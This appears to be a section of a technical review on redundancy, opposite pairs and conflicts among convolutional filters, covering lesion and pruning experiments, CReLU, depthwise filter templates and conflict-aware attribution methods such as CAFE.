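Exact Shapley values can't be computed for a large network because there are too many sets of filters to evaluate. Ghorbani and Zou estimated them for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 by sampling random orders in which to remove the filters. They stopped following an order once accuracy had collapsed, and concentrated the sampling on filters that might belong to the top 100. This still took about 45 million forward passes and 21 hours on 100 machines. To disable a filter, they fixed its output at its average instead of at zero. Disabling twenty random filters did not change accuracy on ImageNet, but disabling the ten with the highest values reduced it from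 74% to 38%, and disabling the top twenty reduced it to 8%.

These results show that the method finds filters the network can't spare. It is less informative about filters with substitutes, because Inception-v3 stops working once about 10% of its filters are removed at random. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network works perfectly up to that point and not at all beyond it. If we remove filters in random order, an irreplaceable filter gets credit when it is among the first tenth removed, which happens with probability 1/10. One of two interchangeable filters gets credit only if its partner has already been removed by then, which happens with probability 1/200. Together, the pair gets a tenth of the irreplaceable filter's credit, although losing both does just as much damage. The half credit that each interchangeable filter got in the small example therefore doesn't carry over to a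 network this fragile.

### Measuring relevance and replaceability separately

Safaai and colleagues scored relevance and replaceability separately in three image classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2. They trained each classifier five times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using a different random start each time. They computed several scores for every channel from 5,000 training images.

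Input capture measures how strongly a channel varies:

I_X(i) = ½ log(1 + s_i/σ²), with s_i = w_iᵀ Σ_X w_i

Here w_i is the filter's weight vector and Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the patches it receives, so s_i is the variance of the filter's weighted sum. The constant σ² is the median of s_i in the layer. A channel with the median variance therefore scores ½ log 2, or about 0.35.

Peer overlap measures how much a channel has in common with the rest of its layer:

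R(i) = average over all other channels j of −½ log(1 − ρ_ij²)

where ρ_ij is the correlation between the two channels across images and positions. A correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.14 to the average and a correlation of 0.99 contributes 1.96. The correlations use values from before the ReLU, so a pair of opposite filters counts as complete overlap.

Task information has the same form, I_T(i) = −½ log(1 − ρ_Ti²), where ρ_Ti is the correlation between the channel's average activation on an image and the network's margin. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.

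The main result is that input capture and task information had an average rank correlation of 0.012 within a layer. But input capture measures signal strength, and only indirectly replaceability. Peer overlap measures replaceability more directly, and it had a correlation of about 0.05 with a score that ranks channels almost exactly as task information does. By both comparisons, a channel's relevance barely predicts whether its layer contains a substitute.

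The two properties were not separate from the beginning. In untrained networks, the correlation between input capture and task information was 0.71 for ResNet-18 and 0.72 for VGG-16. After ten passes through the training data, it had fallen to 0.39 and 0.05, and it ended at 0.22 and 0.02. Safaai and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simplified linear model. Input capture rises fastest when the weights move along Σ_X w_i, towards the patterns that vary most in the input. Task information rises fastest along

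c − (b_i / (σ² + s_i)) · Σ_X w_i

where c is the covariance between the input and the margin, and b_i = w_iᵀc. The subtracted term takes out part of the movement that would only make the channel vary more. If the patterns that predict the answer are not the ones that vary most, the two directions have little in common, and training can change one score without changing the other.

Some of the fall may occur because input capture depends on the length of a filter's weights, which batch normalisation makes nearly irrelevant to the network's output. Safaai and colleagues rescaled filters and adjusted the normalisation to compensate. The networks' predictions stayed practically the same, but the ranking of filters by size changed almost completely. Filters in a layer usually start training with similar lengths and then drift apart, so their ranking by input capture can change for reasons that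 don't affect what the network does. Peer overlap doesn't have this problem because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Estimates of task information are also uncertain. When Safaai and colleagues used a method that doesn't assume a linear relation, the new ranking of channels had an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.10 with the old one, depending on the network. Because the two estimates barely agree, a near-zero correlation between task information and another measure is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. However, the same formulas gave a strong relation in untrained networks, so they are not simply too noisy to detect one.

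### What a one-peer hull means

An average overlap can't distinguish one close substitute from many distant relatives. In a layer of 256 channels, a single peer with a correlation of 0.99 adds as much to the average as a correlation of 0.12 with every peer. Safaai and colleagues therefore also looked for each channel's "hull", the smallest set of peers that explains the channel nearly as well as all its peers do. Let E(S) be the share of the channel's variance that the best weighted sum of the peers in S reproduces. The hull is the smallest S for which

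E(S) ≥ 0.95 · E(all peers)

They built each hull by adding the most helpful peer at every step and stopped at ten, so the result approximates the smallest set.

In the layers nearest the input, 28% to 48% of channels had a hull of one peer. Safaai and colleagues describe channels with one-peer hulls as having a near-duplicate in the same layer. In the deepest layers, 67% to 78% of channels had hulls of ten peers, the maximum allowed.

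The definition doesn't support that description, because it compares one peer with all the peers together, not with the channel itself. If all the peers together explain 99% of a channel's variance and the best one explains 95%, the hull is one peer, and that peer is a near-duplicate of the channel, with a correlation of about 0.97. If all the peers together explain 10% and the best one explains 9.6%, the hull is still one peer, but its correlation with the channel is only 0.31, and the peers leave 90% of the channel's variance unexplained. To tell these cases apart we need E(all peers), which Safaai and colleagues do not report for the one-peer hulls.

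If one peer explains at least 95% of a channel's variance, that channel's hull must be a single peer, since E(all peers) can't exceed 1. So near-duplicates in this sense make up at most 28% to 48% of the channels in those early layers, and possibly far fewer. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found few near-duplicates by weight in the first layer of a small CNN. Their finding is compatible even with a high share here, because filters with different weights can have similar feature maps.

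The hulls of deep layers are ambiguous in the same way. A hull of ten shows that the part of a channel that its peers can explain is spread over many of them, but not how large that part is. Even so, explaining a deep channel by comparing it only with its nearest peer will usually miss some of the overlap.

### Removing channels and rebuilding them from their peers

To test directly whether the remaining filters can replace a missing one, Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels, one at a time and without retraining, from layers at three depths in each of the 15 networks. They call each removal a lesion and measure its damage as the rise in the network's loss.

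Scores based on peers only weakly predicted the damage from removing a channel. Ranking channels by low input capture alone had a correlation of 0.125 with low damage. Adding a measure of compact support, which is the variance that the peers explain divided by the size of the hull, raised the correlation to 0.171. Among pairs of channels with matched input capture, the channel with the better combined score did less damage 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a larger set of 130,400 measurements, input capture and peer overlap together accounted for only 3.8% of the variation in damage. An engineer could not use these scores to predict with any confidence what removing a particular channel will do.

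The second test gave a much clearer result. For each removed channel, Safaai and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of eight peers that came as close as possible to the channel's activations. They fed this reconstruction into the network in the channel's place and calculated

recovery = (damage from the lesion − damage with the reconstruction) / damage from the lesion

This fraction is unstable when the lesion does almost no damage, so they examined lesions that raised the loss by more than 0.001. The reconstruction helped in 84.3% of these cases and recovered a median of 68.7% of the damage. For lesions that raised the loss by more than 0.005, the figures were 89.9% and 79.9%.

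So the peers usually contain much of the information the network loses, even when the lesion harms performance. The network doesn't recover that information by itself, because the later layers keep their old reading weights. The experimenters had to compute a new combination of peers and put it in the removed channel's place. With the reading weights of 5.5 and −4.5, removing a channel would do great damage, but copying its twin into its place would repair all of it. Anyone who calls a channel "redundant" should therefore specify whether they mean that the network tolerates its removal or that its peers could be used to rebuild it.

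Part of the recovery may also come from restoring the channel's average level. A fitted reconstruction normally restores this average as well as the channel's changes from image to image, and a lesion that fixes the channel at an unusual value can do harm just because the value is unusual. Replacing the channel with a constant at its average would show how much of the 68.7% depends on information from the peers.

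Relevance did not explain the recovery. Among channels with similar task information, recovery had a correlation of 0.218 with the accuracy of the reconstruction and correlations close to zero with task information and input capture. A positive correlation is expected, since a better reconstruction should repair more damage, but this one is modest. A reconstruction can match most of a channel's variance and still miss the small part that a later unit uses, as in the example of the two near-duplicates with reading weights of 5 and −5.

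### Pruning many channels

Pruning removes many channels at once to make a network smaller and faster. Safaai and colleagues ranked the channels of each network by various scores, removed between 10% and 95% of them, and retrained the pruned network for at most 200 batches of images. The following table summarises accuracy across the pruning levels, at equal savings in computation. Higher values are better. "Local" scores use input capture, peer overlap or both, and "task-based" scores use task information or measures derived from it.

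| How the channels were ranked | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local score | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Best task-based score | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Size of the filter's weights | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Random choice | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |

The best local score beat the best task-based score in all three networks and in 11 further combinations of network and dataset. Keeping the channels most relevant to the task is evidently a poor way to prune. On VGG-16, however, weight size worked best, and even random choice beat the best local score. Safaai and colleagues suggest that VGG-16's filters differ less than MobileNetV2's in how much variance they capture relative to their weight size, which would make weight size a good proxy for input capture. But by their own measurements, ResNet-18's filters differ even less in this respect, and weight size did worse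 than random choice on that network.

The pruning results are also only indirect evidence of whether the remaining filters can replace a removed one. Penalising overlap with peer filters only slightly improved a ranking by input capture on ResNet-18 and VGG-16, so the local scores may work more because they track signal strength than because they identify filters that have substitutes. Results after retraining also don't show whether the remaining filters could already do what the removed ones did, because they can learn to do it during retraining.

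Safaai and colleagues draw a limited conclusion. Their strongest evidence comes from CIFAR-100, and in a more modern network, ConvNeXt-T, input capture and task information were more closely related, with a correlation of 0.154. They treat their scores as approximations, not literal amounts of information. Pruning results also depend on how much retraining follows and how the removals are divided among layers. They looked for substitutes mainly within one layer, but later layers might also compensate for a removed filter.

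### Intervening on several channels together

When several channels carry the same information, an experimenter can change all of them at once. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this with a CNN that steers a mouse through pictures of mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes steers the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

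Mini and colleagues examined the feature maps of a 128-channel layer halfway through the network and found 11 channels with high activations at the position of the cheese. A per-filter explanation would give all 11 the same label. To check that later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced the activations of all 11 with activations from a different maze, which avoids the unnatural values that zeroing can produce. They then looked at the network's preferred move at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. The preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels thus affect the decision mostly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they carry other information as well.

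The result was weaker when measured across every open square in 30 mazes. The move probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the corresponding changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues point out that an average over all squares can hide a large effect at a few important ones. Even so, the label "position of the cheese" is clearly an approximation.

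They also wrote false cheese positions into the layer. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit to each of the 11 channels. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that don't pass through these channels.

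One channel was therefore nearly as effective as 11 for giving the network a false goal. This doesn't show that the other channels could replace one that is removed. A strong signal in channel 55 may be enough to redirect the mouse even if the network would steer badly without it. To test this, an experimenter would leave the cheese where it is, disable only channel 55, and compare the damage with that from disabling all 11.

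## Opposite filters and families of variants

The 11 cheese channels of the maze network all respond to the same object. In the four-filter layer, by contrast, filters A = (1, −1) and B = (−1, 1) never respond to the same patch, because their weights are negatives of each other. One set of weights is therefore redundant, but the rank calculation for that layer showed that no weighted sum of the other channels reproduces B's output after the ReLU.

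### Why a ReLU favours opposite pairs

Without a ReLU, B would be redundant, because a later unit could get B's output, −(x₁ − x₂), by giving A a negative weight. With a ReLU, A outputs 0 on both (1, 3) and (2, 2), so A's output alone doesn't distinguish a brighter right pixel from two equal pixels. B outputs 2 and 0 on these patches. Subtracting B from A restores the signed contrast, which is 2 on (3, 1), −2 on (1, 3) and 0 on (2, 2). *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) applies this identity to whole layers: if every filter has a negative, the ReLU only splits each sum into a positive and a negative part, and no information is lost.

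Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, looked for such pairs in AlexNet. They scaled each filter's weight vector wᵢ to length 1 and searched the layer for the filter that points most nearly the opposite way. The pairing score of filter i is

μ(i) = minimum over j of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩

or the lowest cosine similarity between filter i and any filter in its layer. In the four-filter layer, A, B and C all score −1 and D scores 0. A and C have the same partner, B, so low scores don't mean that a layer divides neatly into pairs.

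The minimum over many filters is usually below zero even for random weights, so Shang and colleagues compared AlexNet's filters with random ones. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 363 weights each, and random filters of that number and size typically score about −0.13. The trained filters scored clearly lower, and their scores moved gradually towards zero from the second layer to the fifth. *PupilNet* (2016), which describes a small CNN for locating pupils in images of eyes, also reports that the network's filters developed to some extent in pairs of a filter and its inverse.

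Random weights are an imperfect comparison because trained first-layer filters are mostly smooth stripes and blobs, which leaves them fewer ways to differ. If 96 filters were random mixtures of only ten basic patterns, a typical score would be about −0.7 even if the filters had no tendency to form pairs. Some of the gap between trained and random filters may therefore come from smoothness.

### Sharing one filter between both signs

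Shang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the nonlinearity. Their concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, gives each filter two output channels:

CReLU(s) = (ReLU(s), ReLU(−s))

Filter A alone then supplies the outputs of both A and B, so the network gains nothing by learning B. If the ReLU causes the pairs, they should disappear. In an ImageNet classifier with CReLU in its first four layers, the pairing scores in those layers did match those of random filters. This also weakens the objection about smoothness, since this network's first-layer filters are as large and as numerous as AlexNet's and there is no obvious reason they would be less smooth. But the rest of the network differs from AlexNet, so CReLU was not the only change.

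CReLU also made the networks more accurate. The table gives average test errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 over ten training runs, each with a different tenth of the training images held out:

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | 1.4 million | 10.20% | 38.52% |
| ReLU, twice as many filters | 5.6 million | 9.87% | 36.73% |
| Absolute value | 1.4 million | 10.26% | 37.24% |
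| CReLU | 2.8 million | 9.39% | 33.76% |
| CReLU, half as many filters | 0.7 million | 9.44% | 36.20% |

The smaller CReLU network made fewer errors than the baseline on both datasets with half the parameters. It also beat the ReLU network with eight times as many parameters.

This gain may not come entirely from removing redundant weights. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, the smaller CReLU network had a higher training error than the baseline (4.73% versus 1.09%) but a lower test error. Shang and colleagues suggest that CReLU reduces overfitting, perhaps because keeping both signs makes training harder.

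The ImageNet results are consistent with the pairing of opposite filters weakening with depth. Using CReLU in the first four layers reduced the error from 41.8% to 39.8%, and extending it to seven or nine layers did not reduce it further. In all these experiments, CReLU removes the need for a second set of weights but keeps both channels, so the results are evidence that opposite filters have redundant weights but do not show that one of their outputs could be dropped.

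### Detecting an edge of either polarity

The first layer of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, consists largely of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. The weights of a Gabor filter form a few light and dark stripes that fade towards the border of the window. These Gabor filters almost always come in opposite pairs, which suggests what the second output is for.

A single Gabor filter detects an edge only at some positions within its window. A one-dimensional filter with weights (−1, 2, −1) has the same limitation. As it slides across an edge between dark (0) and bright (1) pixels, it covers the patches (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which give sums of −1 and 1. After the ReLU, the filter responds only to the second patch, and its negative, (1, −2, 1), responds only to the first. Adding the two channels gives 1 for both patches.

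The second layer of InceptionV1 is a 1×1 convolution, and some of its units add up Gabor channels in this way. They have positive weights on several filters with similar orientations, including opposite ones. They therefore respond to an edge whichever side is darker, and its exact position matters little. The corresponding unit in the four-filter example computes

A + B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|

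Neither filter could compute this alone. The result should be 2 on (1, 3) and 0 on (2, 2), but A outputs 0 on both. B likewise outputs 0 on both (3, 1) and (2, 2), though the result should be 2 on (3, 1). So B is necessary for the edge detector, even though its weights could be copied from A's.

If later layers needed only the magnitude of each filter's sum s, a network could output |s| and discard the sign. Shang and colleagues also tested this, and it beat the baseline on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, using the absolute value in the first four layers gave an error of 41.1%, slightly better than the baseline but worse than CReLU's 39.8%, and using it in nine layers raised the error to 43.3%. The sign therefore seems useful, though CReLU's lead may come partly from having twice as many channels for the same number of filters.

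The weights that later layers apply to the two channels of a CReLU filter provide more direct evidence. A layer that only adds the channels gives them equal weights (a correlation of 1), and one that only subtracts them gives them opposite weights (a correlation of −1). In a network with seven CReLU layers, Shang and colleagues found average correlations of 0.13 to 0.46, depending on the layer, compared with 0.08 to 0.17 for channels from different filters. Signed correlations between unrelated channels should average about zero, so these figures are probably magnitudes. If so, later layers mostly use the two channels in different ways instead of just adding or subtracting them.

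### Before and after the ReLU

A correlation between A and B gives a different answer depending on whether it uses values from before or after the ReLU. Suppose the contrast s = x₁ − x₂ varies across patches as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Before the ReLU, the two filters have a correlation of −1. After it, they are never positive together, so the average of their product is 0. Each channel has a mean of 1/√(2π) and a mean square of ½, which gives

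correlation = (0 − 1/(2π)) / (½ − 1/(2π)) = −1/(π − 1) ≈ −0.47

A linear prediction of A from B now explains only 22% of A's variance instead of all of it. This figure depends on the distribution of contrast. If the average contrast is one standard deviation above zero, the correlation is −0.40. The cosine similarity of the two feature maps is 0 in either case, because they are never active at the same position.

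The pair contributes an infinite amount to Safaai and colleagues' peer-overlap score, which uses correlations between pre-ReLU activations. It would contribute only 0.12 if the score used post-ReLU activations.

This difference affects whether one filter can replace the other. Before the ReLU, an experimenter can recover B exactly by multiplying A's sum by −1. Later units can't do this, because they receive A only after the ReLU, which sets it to 0 wherever B is active. A high overlap in an early layer may therefore come from opposite pairs, which are poor substitutes for each other.

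Trained filters also have biases, which change how the two channels divide up the patches but leave the pairing score at −1. If A and B each have a bias of 1, both output 1 on the patch (2, 2), and both are active whenever the contrast is smaller than 1. With biases of −1, neither responds to contrasts that small.

### Families of rotated copies

The first five layers of InceptionV1 have 1,056 channels, and often a dozen of them detect the same feature in different orientations or colours. Curve detectors form one such family. People grouped the channels by inspecting them, and some of the groups are just for convenience.

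*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines a less obvious family of 15 channels that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. A sharply focused object in front of a blurred background often activates them. In tests with rotated synthetic patterns, each channel responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full 360 degrees.

The filters resemble one another because their weights follow the same pattern. All 15 take input from the same two groups of channels in the previous layer, one sensitive to fine texture and one to coarse. Each filter has positive weights for fine texture on one side of its window and negative weights on the other, with the signs reversed for coarse texture. Rotating this pattern turns one filter in the family into another. Similar families occur in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always about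 30% of the way through the network, so they are not an accident of one training run.

How redundant is a family like this? For simple edge filters there is an exact answer. Let h and v be the horizontal and vertical change in brightness at some position. A filter for direction φ then computes

s = h·cos φ + v·sin φ

so two filters are enough to produce every direction, as Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, point out for filters of this kind. Twelve such filters, 30 degrees apart, have rank 2 before the ReLU, and ten of them are redundant.

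After the ReLU, the rank rises to 8. The twelve filters form six opposite pairs. Subtracting one channel of each pair from the other restores the sums from before the ReLU, which have rank 2. Adding the two channels gives the absolute values of those sums, and on images with edges in all directions, none of the six absolute values is a weighted sum of the others. So only four of the twelve channels are redundant in the sense that they are weighted sums of the other eight.

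Grouping filters by cosine similarity can put nearly opposite filters in the same group. Two edge filters that differ by an angle φ have a similarity of cos φ. If 15 of them are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are 24 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.91, so they count as duplicates at a threshold of 0.9. Linking each filter to its neighbours then puts all 15 in one group, including pairs with a similarity of −0.98. Replacing the group with its average filter, as in the merging experiments described earlier, would leave a filter whose weights are all zero.

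### Similar filters on different input channels

Some networks that use depthwise convolution contain thousands of filters with nearly the same shape. In depthwise convolution, each filter reads only one input channel, and a 1×1 convolution then combines the results. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) compared over a million of these filters from trained image classifiers and found about ten recurring shapes. These include on-centre filters, which have positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them, and off-centre filters, which have the reverse. Other shapes resemble edge detectors or crosses.

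The proportion of filters that fit one of the shapes ranged from 57% in ConvMixer to 97% in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Unlike AlexNet's opposite pairs, the shapes appeared at every depth. But a filter needed a cosine similarity of only 0.7 to match a template, so two filters matched to the same template could be at right angles to each other.

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the list to eight templates. They replaced every depthwise filter with a·g + b, where g is the closest template and a and b are constants fitted to that filter. Without any retraining, this had the following effect on ImageNet accuracy:

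| Network | Depthwise filters | Original accuracy | With eight templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% |

Eight random templates reduced accuracy to 1% or less. The constant a can be negative, so this method, like the overlap score, treats a filter and its negative as having the same shape.

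Most of the remaining loss disappears if the network can adjust its other weights. Lindeberg and colleagues trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its depthwise filters frozen to the eight templates and reached 82.70%, compared with 82.79% for the ordinary version. However, they assigned the templates based on the filters of a fully trained network and started the remaining weights from a pretrained one. The test therefore shows that eight shapes are enough once the network has a good assignment of shapes to channels.

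This doesn't mean that most of the 6,624 filters are redundant. Suppose two depthwise filters both have the weights (1, −1), but one reads channel p and the other channel q. If p contains (3, 1) and q contains (1, 3), their weighted sums are 2 and −2. Written as ordinary filters over both channels, their weights are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. One filter could not replace both, because they process different inputs. A label such as "horizontal edge" describes the operation both perform, but what each detects in the image also depends on what its input channel represents.

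Opposite shapes also have a different role in ConvNeXt than in AlexNet. ConvNeXt has only a normalisation step between the depthwise filters and the 1×1 convolution, with no ReLU or similar function, so negative sums aren't set to zero. The 1×1 convolution can turn an off-centre response into an on-centre one by changing the sign of the weight it applies to that response, apart from a small effect on the normalisation. The argument that a ReLU makes both signs necessary therefore doesn't apply to ConvNeXt.

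Opposite shapes can also occur inside a single filter of an ordinary convolutional layer, among its grids of weights for different input channels. In *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, Frija-Altarac (2025) found that the grids of a filter in VGG16 and ResNet50 tend to follow one dominant orientation, with some pointing in opposite directions along it. For example, a filter with weights (1, −1) on red and (−1, 1) on blue responds to a change from red to blue. The two grids together produce one output channel, so neither has its own feature map to explain.

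### What a description of one member leaves out

The description "responds when the left pixel is brighter" is true of A whether or not the layer contains B. It does not specify what an output of 0 means, since A outputs 0 both when the pixels are equal and when the right one is brighter. Only B distinguishes these cases. The description also does not predict the effect of removing A. Without A, the output of the unit that computes |x₁ − x₂| would fall from 2 to 0 on the patch (3, 1) but stay at 2 on (1, 3), so the unit would still detect half of the edges.

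In larger families, a correct description of one filter can suggest a distinction that doesn't matter to later layers. "Fine texture on the left, coarse on the right" may describe a high-low frequency detector accurately, but one vertical boundary detector in the next layer responds strongly to such detectors whichever side has the fine texture. Of the 20 units in that layer with the largest weights on the family, eight help detect boundaries. Some units also have negative weights on these detectors, so a continuous surface activates them more than an interrupted one. The top images for a single detector don't show how later units use its output.

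One remedy is to describe the family as a whole. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) trains an auxiliary model on a layer of InceptionV1. The model uses the layer's activations on an image to predict the activations on rotated and reflected copies. Each feature it learns therefore specifies a pattern of channels for every orientation, which a description of one channel can't do.

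Opposite responses also occur outside image recognition. In *Visualising and Explaining Deep Learning Models for Speech Quality Prediction*, Tilkorn, Mittag and Möller (2021) studied NISQA, a network that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of transmitted speech. Its convolutional part has 20 output channels. Channel 7 responds to speech and channel 16 to the absence of a voice. Three other channels also respond to silence, but less distinctly than channel 16.

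Tilkorn and colleagues also used conductance to trace outputs 8 and 11 back to the second convolutional layer. In the speech segment they show, both outputs depend on the same structure in the input, but with opposite signs. This is a visual comparison of attributions, so it doesn't establish that any two filters have opposite weights. But it does show that explaining one output alone would be incomplete, because the structure that raises one lowers the other. A recurrent network then combines all 20 channels into the quality score, and its weights determine whether the opposite responses cancel or reinforce each other.

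## Filters that push one output in opposite directions

Two channels conflict on a given input if they push the output of the same later unit in opposite directions. This depends on the later unit and the input, so comparing the filters' weight vectors can't establish a conflict. In the four-filter layer, the opposite filters A and B together compute |x₁ − x₂|. The duplicates A and C cancel on the patch (3, 1) when a later unit gives them weights of 1 and −½, but they don't conflict at that unit on (1, 3), because both output 0.

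### Defining and measuring a conflict

Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, define conflict by the effect of removing some of a unit's inputs. Removing an input means setting it to a reference value, usually zero, so for channels it amounts to ablation. Let f(all) be the unit's output with every input present. A set of inputs S counteracts another set T if

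[f(all) − f(without S)] / [f(without S) − f(without S and T)] < 0

The denominator is the change that T makes to the output while S is absent. The numerator is the further change when S returns. A negative ratio means that S reverses some or all of what T did. Two sets conflict if either one counteracts the other.

Their running example is a toy diagnostic unit that computes ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain, which suggests a heart attack. x₂ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both inputs are 1, the sum is −0.1 and the output is 0. When only x₁ is 1, the output is 0.9, and when both are 0, the output is 0. The ratio of the change from adding x₂ to the change from x₁ alone is (0 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0) = −1, so x₂ counteracts x₁. x₁ does not counteract x₂, because x₂ alone leaves the output at 0 and there is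 no change to reverse, but the two still conflict because only one input has to counteract the other.

The size of a counteraction is the smaller of the two changes in the ratio:

m(S, T) = min( |f(all) − f(without S)|, |f(without S) − f(without S and T)| )

or 0 if S does not counteract T. The magnitude of the conflict is the larger of m(S, T) and m(T, S), which is 0.9 in the example. Taking the smaller change limits the measure to the part that really cancels. If a unit computes ReLU(D − A), its output on the patch (3, 1) is 4 − 2 = 2. Channel D alone would raise the output by 4 and A takes away 2, so the magnitude is 2.

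Several channels can counteract the same channel. Suppose a unit reads A with weight 1 and both C and D with weight −½. On (3, 1) the sum is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, so the output is 0. Removing either C or D alone brings the sum to 0, which leaves the output at 0, but removing both raises the output to 2. Removing A doesn't change the output either. Ablating one channel at a time therefore gives all three a score of zero, although A would activate the unit if C and D were both zero.

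### Why common attribution methods miss conflicts

In the diagnostic unit, the second symptom lowers the output from 0.9 to 0. The ReLU is off when both symptoms are present, so a small change in either input has no effect and both gradients are 0. Multiplying gradient by input therefore gives both symptoms a score of 0, and a reader would wrongly conclude that neither affected the result.

Several more elaborate methods give the same answer:

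- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Here the output is 0, so there is nothing to divide.
- DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced, explains the difference between an input and a reference. Its Rescale rule replaces the gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its sum, which is 0/(−0.1) = 0.
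- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. At every point (t, t) on that line the sum is −0.1t, so the ReLU never switches on. A path that raised x₁ first would have reached an output of 0.9 before x₂ brought it back down.

Dejl and colleagues call a conflict hidden if the counteracted inputs have a total score of zero, and underreported if that score is smaller than the conflict's magnitude. It is both if the scores of the two conflicting sets of inputs do not have opposite signs. All four methods hide the conflict between the symptoms.

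They don't have this problem when a single ReLU is on. For ReLU(D − A) on the patch (3, 1), gradient times activation gives D a score of 4 and A a score of −2, which are their actual contributions. The scores change abruptly when the ReLU turns on. In another example from Dejl and colleagues, a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with x₁ fixed at 1. As x₂ moves from −1.01 to −0.99, the output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the score for x₁ jumps from 0 to 1 and the score for x₂ drops from 0 to −0.99.

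DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, that partly fixes this by handling the positive and negative parts of a unit's sum separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that the rule averages the positive part's effect when it is added before the negative part and when it is added after. In the diagnostic unit, x₁ contributes 0.9 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its score is 0.45. By the same calculation, x₂ gets −0.45. These scores show the conflict, but understate it by half under Dejl and colleagues' definition.

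RevealCancel can still hide a conflict when an input acts through two units. Dejl and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Filters A and B can do this if a later unit computes 1 − A − B. On the patch (1, 1), each pixel pushes one filter up and the other down, so both filters output 0 and the final 1 comes from the bias alone. RevealCancel gives the left pixel −½ for its effect through A and +½ for its effect through B. These scores add up to 0, as do the right pixel's.

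### Keeping positive and negative influence apart

Dejl and colleagues propose Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE), which carries two totals forward through the network, one for influence that raises a unit's output and one for influence that lowers it. Each input's difference from the reference starts in the positive total if it is above zero and in the negative total otherwise. In the diagnostic unit, both symptoms start with a positive total of 1.

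In a weighted sum, a positive weight keeps positive influence in the positive total and negative influence in the negative total, while a negative weight switches them. Each bias is added to the total that matches its sign. The unit's sum therefore has a positive total of 0.9, from x₁, and a negative total of 1, from x₂. An ordinary forward pass would keep only the difference, −0.1.

The ReLU needs more care because it can erase an influence completely. CAFE calculates two versions of the totals after it. One includes only the change visible in the output, which here is 0. The other also includes what the positive total would have produced alone, ReLU(0.9) = 0.9. CAFE adds this amount to both totals, so their difference still equals the actual change in the output. A setting c between 0 and 1 mixes the versions:

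total = (1 − c) · visible effect + c · effect including cancelled influence

A backward pass then divides the final totals among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed. For the diagnostic unit with both symptoms present, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT Rescale, Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 0.45 | −0.45 |
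| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

CAFE can also keep an input's positive and negative scores separate. In the network that computes 1 − A − B, CAFE with c = 1 gives each pixel a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1. Subtracting one from the other would give 0, the same uninformative score that RevealCancel produces, so an informative result here depends on keeping the scores separate as well as on the setting of c.

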